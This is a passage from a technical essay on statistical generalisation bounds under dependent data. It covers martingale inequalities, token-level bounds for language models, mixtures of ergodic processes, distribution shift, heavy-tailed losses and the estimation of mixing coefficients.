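The X_t are martingale differences, so they are uncorrelated whatever the process. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences. For losses between 0 and 1, the constants are the same as for independent data, and the margin over 100,000 steps is again 0.0043.

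The bound limits the distance between the empirical risk and the average next-step risk along the observed path, so the target itself varies with the dependent sample. For the constant model on the two-state machine, this average has a standard deviation of 0.0062 around the stationary risk, almost as large as the empirical risk's 0.0069. On a path where the nearly frozen machine stays in A, the bound is correct but, like the comparison with a tangent sequence, does not show that the constant model's stationary risk is 1/2.

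Freedman's inequality is the Bernstein version for martingales, and its leading term uses the conditional variances. These are unknown, since they depend on the true distribution of each observation given the past. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace them with observable quantities. Before each observation, the analyst writes down a forecast Y_t of the loss. Let V be the average squared difference between losses and forecasts, and let no loss exceed its forecast by more than B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average next-step risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

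BC + 2√(VC),

where C is ln(1/δ)/n plus a small correction. The forecasts may be poor: a bad one makes V larger but does not invalidate the bound.

The proof uses the identity for v(a) again. If X has mean zero and μ is any number with X − μ > −1, then

E[exp(X − v(X − μ))] = (1 − μ)e^μ ≤ 1.

Only the expected value of X matters, so μ can absorb the forecast error. Multiplying such factors over time and optimising over a scale parameter gives the inequality. Peel, Anthoine and Ralaivola had already published an empirical Bernstein inequality for martingales in 2013, though Finzi and colleagues believed theirs was the first martingale inequality whose variance term can be computed from the data.

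### Token-level bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding ones. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token. Earlier guarantees treated whole documents as independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, and these guarantees were informative only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

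Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, applied Azuma's inequality to single tokens. Two further steps make this work for a trained model. Mixing the model's predictions with a small uniform probability for every token keeps the loss bounded. A union bound then covers all models that the learner might have produced, with a smaller share of δ for models that take more bits to describe. If the compressed model takes S bits, the loss has range B and there are n tokens, the margin is about

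B √((S ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

They evaluated the bound for publicly available models after compressing their weights. The GPT-2 models used OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens, and the LLaMA2 models used Amber, with 1.2 trillion. A bound is informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
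| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Larger models have weaker guarantees, although their training loss is lower. Both LLaMA2 models in the table store about two bits per weight, so ten times as many parameters make the margin about three times as large. The bounds do reflect the use of context. The bound is 9.0 bits for a compressed GPT-2 that sees the two preceding tokens, but 15.3 bits for a frequency table over the same contexts, because the frequency table takes many bits to store.

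Like all martingale bounds, this one concerns the average next-step risk, meaning the loss if each token were redrawn after the same context that occurred in the data. It does not cover new contexts. If the source always continued a given context in the same way, a model that had merely memorised the text would have no gap between its training loss and this risk. Lotfi and colleagues argue that real continuations vary enough to make the risk meaningful. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the source, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because both quantities improve steadily with model size and the study compared only a few sizes.

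Finzi and colleagues tighten the token-level bound with their variance-sensitive inequality. As the forecast of each loss they use the model's own expected loss, computed as if its predicted probabilities were correct. They consider "compute-optimal" training, which uses about 20 tokens per parameter. With b bits per parameter, the complexity C is then about b ln 2/20 for models of any size. For a vocabulary of W tokens, the bound on the gap is the sum of

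- C ln W, the range term
- Σ√C, where Σ measures the observed variation of the losses
- √(2C), the cost of smoothing the predictions
- the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

In the paper's worked example, with 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, the sum is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. The range term contributes 1.2 nats and the variance term only 0.03. At the same complexity, Azuma's inequality would give a margin of at least 2.5 nats. The improvement comes from multiplying the range by C instead of √C, which is possible because the variance is small.

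The experiments used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the text collection they were trained on. Finzi and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits. They dropped the largest model because the rounding failed, and interpolated the values for the two smallest. Σ fell with size, roughly as 0.27 + 8337/N^0.54 for N parameters, which is 0.75 at 70 million and 0.31 at 7 billion. But the range and smoothing terms together come to about 2.0 nats at 4 bits for every model size, so the measured improvement with scale is only in the smaller terms.

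The gap vanishes with scale only if C itself falls. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does, because the information a model absorbs from its data grows only like √N. They estimate this information by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. For the Pythia models, the resulting bounds are weaker than those from counting bits, but they should become stronger beyond 20 to 30 billion parameters. This argument is not a proof. An upper bound on the information in the model requires a lower bound on the length of the shortest description of the data given the model, but the final loss gives only an upper bound on that length. In addition, the guarantee is for the smoothed model with rounded weights, which may not perform exactly like the original.

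### Next-token prediction on new sequences

To cover new contexts, one needs an assumption about the source again. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume N independent sequences of T tokens from a source in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The risk is the expected loss on a new sequence. Let I be the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, which measures how much the model reveals about the data. If the model reads r preceding tokens, chooses from W tokens and has raw output scores between −B and B, the expected gap is at most

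(2B(1 + 2r) + ln W) √(τ_min I/(2NT)),

where τ_min is Paulin's constant, about the mixing time. The factor 1 + 2r arises because each token affects its own prediction and the next r predictions. Like Paulin's inequality, the bound uses worst-case sensitivity and ignores the variance of the losses.

If a deterministic learning algorithm returns a different model for every data set, I equals the entropy of the data. That entropy usually grows in proportion to NT, so the bound does not shrink as the data grow. Kavian and colleagues therefore replace the trained model with a compressed one that has almost the same gap. For a single self-attention layer whose weight matrices have limited size, the bound scales as r²√(τ_min/(NT)), up to logarithms and factors for the size of the weights and the required margin of confidence. Even if all those factors were 1, a context of r = 128 tokens would require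 more than 268 million times the mixing time in tokens for the bound to fall below 1.

The experiments test only whether the generalisation gap grows with context length, as the bound predicts. Kavian and colleagues trained small transformers on a collection of children's stories and on hourly temperatures of an electricity transformer, with contexts of 2 to 128 steps. On the temperature series, the test loss fell from 0.82 to 0.73 as the context grew to 32 hours and then rose slightly, while the gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. This growth fits the prediction, but it could also have occurred because a longer context gives the model more ways to fit accidental patterns. Nobody knows a mixing time for natural text, so the bound can't be calculated for the language models that the token-level bounds cover.

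## Where the assumptions fail

Bounds for dependent data require many constants that nobody knows, such as the mixing time of natural text. Even when the constants are known, a variance argument works only if the variance is finite, falls as the sample grows, and describes fluctuations around the risk that the analyst cares about. Simple examples violate each of these conditions, though a weaker guarantee usually still holds.

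### Correlations that never fade

Suppose that any two losses of a fixed model have correlation 0.01, however far apart they are. By the variance formula for correlated losses, the effective sample size is then

n / (1 + 0.01(n − 1)).

The effective sample size is about 50 for n = 100 and about 99 for n = 10,000, and it never reaches 100. If the model errs half the time, Chebyshev's margin at 95% confidence stays above 0.22 however many observations the analyst collects. Approximate tensorisation with constant C guarantees an effective sample size of at least n/C. C must therefore be at least n/100 here, so no single constant works for all sample sizes.

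For example, when a factory installs a machine, a fair coin might decide whether the model that monitors it will err with probability 0.45 or 0.55. Given that probability, the errors are independent. Each loss has variance 1/4 and any two have covariance 0.05² = 0.0025, so their correlation is 0.01. The empirical risk converges quickly to 0.45 or 0.55, but the expected loss is 0.5. Data from one machine do not reveal the correlation, because the losses are independent given that machine's error rate, so their sample autocorrelations are close to zero.

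This example is a mixture, and so is every stationary process with such correlations. By von Neumann's ergodic decomposition, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic components, and a single realisation comes from only one of them. If all correlations stay at 0.01, time averages do not converge to the expected loss, so there must be more than one component. In the special case of exchangeable sequences, whose joint distribution does not depend on the order of the examples, de Finetti's theorem shows that the components are i.i.d. sequences.

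Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, starts from the extreme case in which all inputs are copies of one random input. The learner sees only the correct label of that input, so it cannot learn any non-trivial class in the usual sense. Pestov therefore asks only for a small expected error on the next input, given the inputs so far. Let s(δ, ε) be the number of independent examples that suffice for uniform convergence to accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ. For exchangeable inputs and noiseless labels, he proves that s(δε, ε/2) examples suffice. With VC dimension 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, his explicit bound is about 14,000 examples, compared with 6,200 for independent inputs. The bound is larger because a finite sample leaves some doubt about which i.i.d. component of the exchangeable distribution generated it. If failure has total probability δε, Markov's inequality shows only that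 its conditional probability given the sample exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) avoids this problem by instead defining the risk as the expected loss within the component that produced the sample, which is the long-run average loss along the continuation of the same path. If the probability of a large gap is at most δ in every component, it is at most δ after averaging over the components, so a mixture needs no more examples than its components do. In the factory, 100,000 observations determine the machine's own error rate to within 0.0043.

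Mixing coefficients also change greatly after this change of view. Shalizi and Kontorovich show that for a mixture of β-mixing processes with weights π_i, β(k) is at least Σ π_i(1 − π_i). This lower bound is 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for a continuous mixture. The block theorem is therefore useless for the mixture, but β(k) is zero within either of the factory's components. Similarly, the moment bounds for the Ising model at low temperature hold only within one phase.

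With this restriction, the guarantee covers only the observed component. If the factory installs the model on other machines, each has its own coin toss, and even a very long record from the first machine does not show whether 0.55 is possible. Finding out requires data from more machines. A total of 100,000 observations from one machine are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones, whereas 1,000 observations from each of 100 machines are equivalent to about 9,100. Pestov states that the learner can predict only future values on the same path and in general does not learn the function itself.

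Conditioning on the component also does not help with the two-state machine that almost never switches, because that machine is ergodic, so it has only one component.

### Convergence without a rate

Within an ergodic component, averages converge, and for classes of finite VC dimension they converge uniformly. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (Adams and Nobel, 2010) proves this for countable classes of sets. One such class contains, for each of countably many classifiers, the set of examples it misclassifies.

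They prove the contrapositive. If the largest difference between a set's relative frequency and its probability does not tend to zero, then for every L the class contains L sets that cut the space into all 2^L possible pieces, so its VC dimension is infinite. The proof uses the ergodic theorem for individual sets but no symmetrisation or concentration inequality, so it gives no rate of convergence.

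No other proof could give a rate that holds for all ergodic processes. Suppose a sample size n sufficed for every such process, and let the two-state machine switch with probability 0.05/n at each step. The machine is ergodic, but with probability at least 0.95 it stays in its starting state for the whole sample. The constant model's empirical risk is then 0 or 1, while its true risk is 1/2, so n is insufficient even for a class of one model. By the theorem, some n suffices for each process, but it depends on the process, and the analyst does not know which process produced the data.

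Convergence can also be very slow for a single process. For example, a machine might stay in state A or B for runs of random length, with a fair coin choosing the state for each run. If the mean run length is finite, the probability that the initial run outlasts the sample tends to zero, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. If this probability falls like 1/ln n, where n is the number of steps, the chance of an error of 1/2 is still 7% after a million steps and 3.6% after 10^12.

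Dependence is also why the class has to be countable. Suppose each sample point is the previous one moved round a circle by a fixed irrational step, and let C_x contain every point that the trajectory through x visits, past or future. Each C_x has probability zero, and two such sets are either identical or disjoint, so together they form a class of VC dimension 1. But the whole sample lies in one of these sets, which therefore has relative frequency 1 for every n. With independent draws, no two points would share a trajectory, and the largest frequency would be 1/n. Adams and Nobel extend their theorem to uncountable classes that a countable subclass approximates well enough, a condition this class does not meet.

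One can obtain the missing rate by adding an assumption, such as a common upper bound on β(k) for all the processes considered. The block method then gives a sample size that works for all of them.

### A small variance around the wrong mean

Suppose the distribution changes over time, as it does when a sensor wears out, and the probability of an error rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 over 10,000 independent readings. The empirical risk concentrates around 0.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.004, but the risk on the next reading is 0.3.

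Kuznetsov and Mohri addressed this problem in 2015 in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*. They give the examples weights q_1, …, q_n that sum to 1, and define the discrepancy as the largest value, over all models h in the class, of

E[ℓ(h, Z_{n+1}) | Z_1, …, Z_n] − Σ q_t E[ℓ(h, Z_t) | Z_1, …, Z_{t−1}].

The discrepancy is the most by which any model's next-step risk can exceed the weighted average of its past next-step risks. The bound on the next-step risk is the sum of the weighted empirical risk, the discrepancy and a fluctuation term that grows with √(Σ q_t²), where q_t is the weight on step t, and with the complexity of the class. The fluctuations come from martingale differences, so the bound holds without stationarity or mixing.

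For the sensor, equal weights give a discrepancy of 0.1. Using only the last 1,000 readings reduces it to 0.01 and raises the standard deviation to 0.014, which is close to the best compromise between the two. But the analyst cannot calculate the discrepancy, because it depends on the expected loss on an example that has not yet arrived. Kuznetsov and Mohri estimate the part that compares recent data with older data, but they have to assume that the change from the recent data to the next step is small.

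That assumption fails when a new regime arrives suddenly, the case that *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a paper of June 2026, studies. The data come from calm and crisis periods. If a fraction π of the training data and a fraction π′ of the future data come from crises, a model's risk changes by

(π′ − π)(R_crisis − R_calm).

For example, suppose a model has risk 0.1 in calm periods and 0.4 in crises. If crises make up 5% of the training data and 30% of the future data, its risk rises by 0.075, which is the increase in the share of crises (0.25) times the gap between the two risks (0.3). The increase in share is the same for every model, so a better choice of model can reduce only the gap.

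Suppose the training data contain no crises. Two possible worlds may be identical on calm days but have opposite labels for a kind of input that occurs only in crises. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so in one of them it errs on at least half of these inputs on average. If the next day is a crisis with probability p, and a crisis day produces such an input with probability ρ, the excess risk in that world is at least pρ/2, however many calm days the training data contain. The paper proves a lower bound of this form.

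It also tests the formula on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. It trains five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index will rise or fall the next day, then tests them on the following two years. A penalty based on the actual share of crisis days in those two years had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in risk. This is weak support, because the paper calculated both quantities from the same difference in crisis shares. The more informative result is that the correlation was only 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the penalty relied on the training data alone for the frequency of crises. Eight years may contain only a few crises, and if crises arrive independently, a count of three has a relative error of nearly 60%.

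### Models that change the data they meet

Publishing a model's forecasts can change the data distribution. Suppose the mean delay on a road is 30 minutes when nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast of θ minutes keeps enough drivers away to change the mean to 30 − 0.5θ minutes. A learner with plenty of old data estimates the mean precisely and forecasts 30 minutes, but once drivers see the forecast, the mean delay falls to 15 minutes. Uniform convergence does not help, because it bounds the gap between each model's empirical risk and its risk under the old distribution, and each forecast changes that distribution differently.

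Retraining works in this example, as the successive forecasts of 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75 approach 20, the one forecast that remains correct after publication. If each extra minute in the forecast shortened the actual delay by more than a minute, the corrections would grow instead. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) shows that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. When a mean is forecast under squared error, as here, the mean must change by less than the forecast does.

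However, the old data do not show how strongly drivers will react. To find out, the operator has to experiment, for instance by publishing different forecasts on randomly chosen days. Feedback can also leave gaps in the data. A lender observes repayments only from applicants its current model accepts, so it has no repayment data on the others, just as a learner trained only on calm days has no data on crises.

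The martingale bounds on the average next-step risk still hold for a model fixed in advance, even if earlier models influenced the data. But they bound its average risk in the situations the earlier models produced, which may differ from those it would produce itself.

### Losses with infinite variance

Bounded losses always have finite variance, but a financial loss or a squared error may not. For example, if a loss exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) for every t ≥ 1, its mean is 3 and its variance is infinite. The right side of Chebyshev's inequality is then infinite for every n. Every term of the Efron–Stein sum for the average loss is also infinite, because redrawing one example changes the average by an amount whose expected square is infinite. The sample variance does not clearly reveal the problem, since it is finite in every sample.

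The average still converges, but slowly. Among a million independent losses, the largest is typically around 10,000, and that loss alone adds 0.01 to the average. For martingale differences X_1, …, X_n and 1 ≤ p ≤ 2, an inequality that von Bahr and Esseen published in 1965 can replace the variance calculation:

E[|X_1 + … + X_n|^p] ≤ 2 Σ E[|X_i|^p].

If the p-th moments are bounded, Markov's inequality then gives an error of order n^(−(1−1/p)). Here every p below 1.5 is allowed, so the rate can be arbitrarily close to n^(−1/3). At n^(−1/3), halving the error takes eight times as many examples, compared with four at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The inequality needs no mixing assumption, but for dependent data it again concerns the average next-step risk.

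For the stationary risk, the analyst can cap each loss at some level B and apply the earlier methods to the capped losses. In the example, this lowers the mean by 2/√B and leaves a variance of at most 4√B. With a million independent losses and B = 10,000, the bias is 0.02 and the standard deviation is at most 0.02. Under approximate tensorisation, the same calculation works for dependent data, with the standard deviation larger by a factor of at most √C. Bounds from sensitivity constants are much looser because they allow for a variance of B²/4. Even for independent losses, they give a standard deviation of B/(2√n), which is 5 for these values. To balance the bias against this standard deviation, the analyst would have to lower B to about 250, where both are about 0.13.

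In either case, the choice of B depends on an assumption about losses larger than any in the sample. For example, a loss of 100 million that occurs once in ten million steps adds 10 to the mean, but a sample of a million steps has a 90% chance of missing it. The literature on unbounded dependent losses is small. Shalizi's *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* recommends a 2009 theorem of Jiang's but warns that it contains constants like 288.

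Dependence can produce the same problem with bounded losses. In the map with an indifferent fixed point, the time a trajectory spends near 0 on one visit has infinite variance when α is 1/2 or more. The total loss over a visit then generally has infinite variance too, although no single loss exceeds 1.

### What one path reveals about mixing

Most of the remedies above depend on a mixing coefficient or a similar constant. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, observed that bounds with unknown coefficients are generally useless in practice, and proposed the first method for estimating β(k) from one path. The analyst makes a histogram of stretches of d successive observations and another of pairs of stretches k steps apart. If the stretches were independent, the second histogram would be close to the product of the first with itself. The estimate is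 half the total absolute difference between the second histogram and that product.

If the process is stationary and β-mixing, the estimate converges to the true coefficient as both n and d grow. But d must grow very slowly, reaching only the order of 7 for a million observations. McDonald and colleagues give no rate, because the dependence that shows only in stretches longer than d may fade arbitrarily slowly as d grows. They bound the error for fixed d, but the bound contains the unknown β at another lag.

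A longer version, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), adds simulations and an application to recession data. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, could not verify some of the main claims in the later published version. They particularly doubt its rate because it does not depend on the dimension of the data. Rates for density estimates depend on the dimension even when the data are independent.

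Grünewälder and Khaleghi obtain rates under stronger assumptions. For a stationary Markov chain with finitely many states and exponentially decaying coefficients, the expected error is of order (ln n)/√n. The analyst must supply a true lower bound on the speed of the decay, but it may be loose if a larger constant is acceptable. The method therefore turns a rough assumption about mixing into a more precise estimate, but still needs the assumption.

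Without any such assumption, one can still estimate sums of mixing coefficients, which appear in many bounds. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) constructs estimates of Σ α(k) and Σ β(k). For every stationary ergodic process, each estimate converges to the sum if it is finite and diverges if it is infinite. The paper left open how to estimate the sum of the φ(k), which involves conditional probabilities given events that may be very rare. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, August 2026) solves this problem by ignoring conditioning events whose observed frequency is below a threshold, and lowering the threshold as the data grow.

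All these results on sums are limits for infinitely long paths, so they give no guarantee at a finite n. For example, if a path of the almost frozen machine stays in A, both histograms of McDonald and colleagues have a single bar, and the estimate of β(k) is zero at every lag, although the true value is close to 1/2.

A single path can provide evidence of strong dependence, but no method can use it to certify weak dependence without an outside assumption. Suppose a procedure gives an upper limit on Σ β(k) that is correct with probability 95% for every stationary ergodic process, and it is applied to n tosses of a coin that is fair 99% of the time but has rare spells, with mean length T, in which it always lands heads. If T is at least n, the sample misses these spells with probability at least 98%, and then looks exactly like n fair tosses. Yet the sum of the β(k) is about 0.02T, which grows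 without bound as T increases. On truly fair tosses, the procedure must therefore give a limit above any given number with probability at least 93%.

### Adding the probability afterwards

Raginsky and Recht go further in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (April 2026), arguing that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution, and that a theory of generalisation should not start from that premise. They propose first comparing a model's loss on two given data sets, old and new, using an inequality that holds for any data. The error term in this inequality measures how much the data sets differ. They use probability only afterwards, to describe when that term is small.

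One of their theorems concerns support vector machines. Each example is a vector u_i with a label y_i of +1 or −1, and no vector is longer than R. Suppose that some vector f satisfies y_i⟨f, u_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every example, where ⟨f, u_i⟩ is the inner product, and let f_S be the shortest such vector. Write f_{−i} for the result of the same training without example i. Then

(1/n) Σ max(1 − y_i⟨f_{−i}, u_i⟩, 0) ≤ R²‖f_S‖²/n.

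Each wrong prediction contributes at least 1 to the sum on the left. If R = 1 and every example is at least 0.1 from the decision boundary, ‖f_S‖² is at most 100. So the learner misclassifies at most 100 of 10,000 examples when it predicts each one from the others. This holds for any such data set, however dependent the examples are.

The proof uses the fact that f_S is a sum of the vectors y_iu_i with non-negative multipliers β_i that add up to ‖f_S‖². Examples far from the boundary have multiplier zero, and removing them changes nothing. Raginsky and Recht show that removing any example i raises its own term in the theorem's sum to at most R²β_i, and adding these limits gives the theorem. If the data are i.i.d. and ‖f_S‖ never exceeds B, taking expectations gives a bound of the best possible order, R²B²/n up to a negligible change in n, on the probability of an error on a new example.

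That last step requires only that the new example and the old ones are exchangeable, not fully independent, because each is then equally likely to be the one left out. The bound on the expected error therefore also covers mixtures of i.i.d. sequences, without any estimate of a correlation. It does not cover time series. If a data set contains every example twice, a copy of each omitted example stays in the training set, and all the leave-one-out errors are zero however high the risk on new data is.

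A defender of probabilistic bounds can answer that the separation moves the unverifiable assumption without removing it. In another of their theorems, the learner chooses the function of smallest norm that fits the old data exactly. Its mean squared error on the new data is at most

D²(‖f_both‖² − ‖f_old‖²),

where f_old is that function, f_both is the smallest function that fits both data sets, and D measures how far the new inputs are from the old ones. To use this before the new labels arrive, one has to assume a limit on ‖f_both‖. No probability is involved, but the old data cannot confirm that limit any more than they can confirm independence.

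The deterministic approach also covers fewer bounds. Raginsky and Recht acknowledge that it has no such straightforward version of PAC-Bayes bounds, or of uniform convergence bounds that use the symmetry behind Rademacher complexity. Probabilistic assumptions can also be tested against data. For example, a few hundred steps of the two-state machine are enough to reject independence.

In some applications, randomness is part of the procedure. If an auditor uses a random number generator to choose 10,000 records from a list of a million, Hoeffding's inequality puts a fixed model's average loss on the chosen records within 0.014 of its average over the whole list, with 95% confidence. This bound requires no assumption about how the records arose or depend on each other, but it does not cover records added to the list later.
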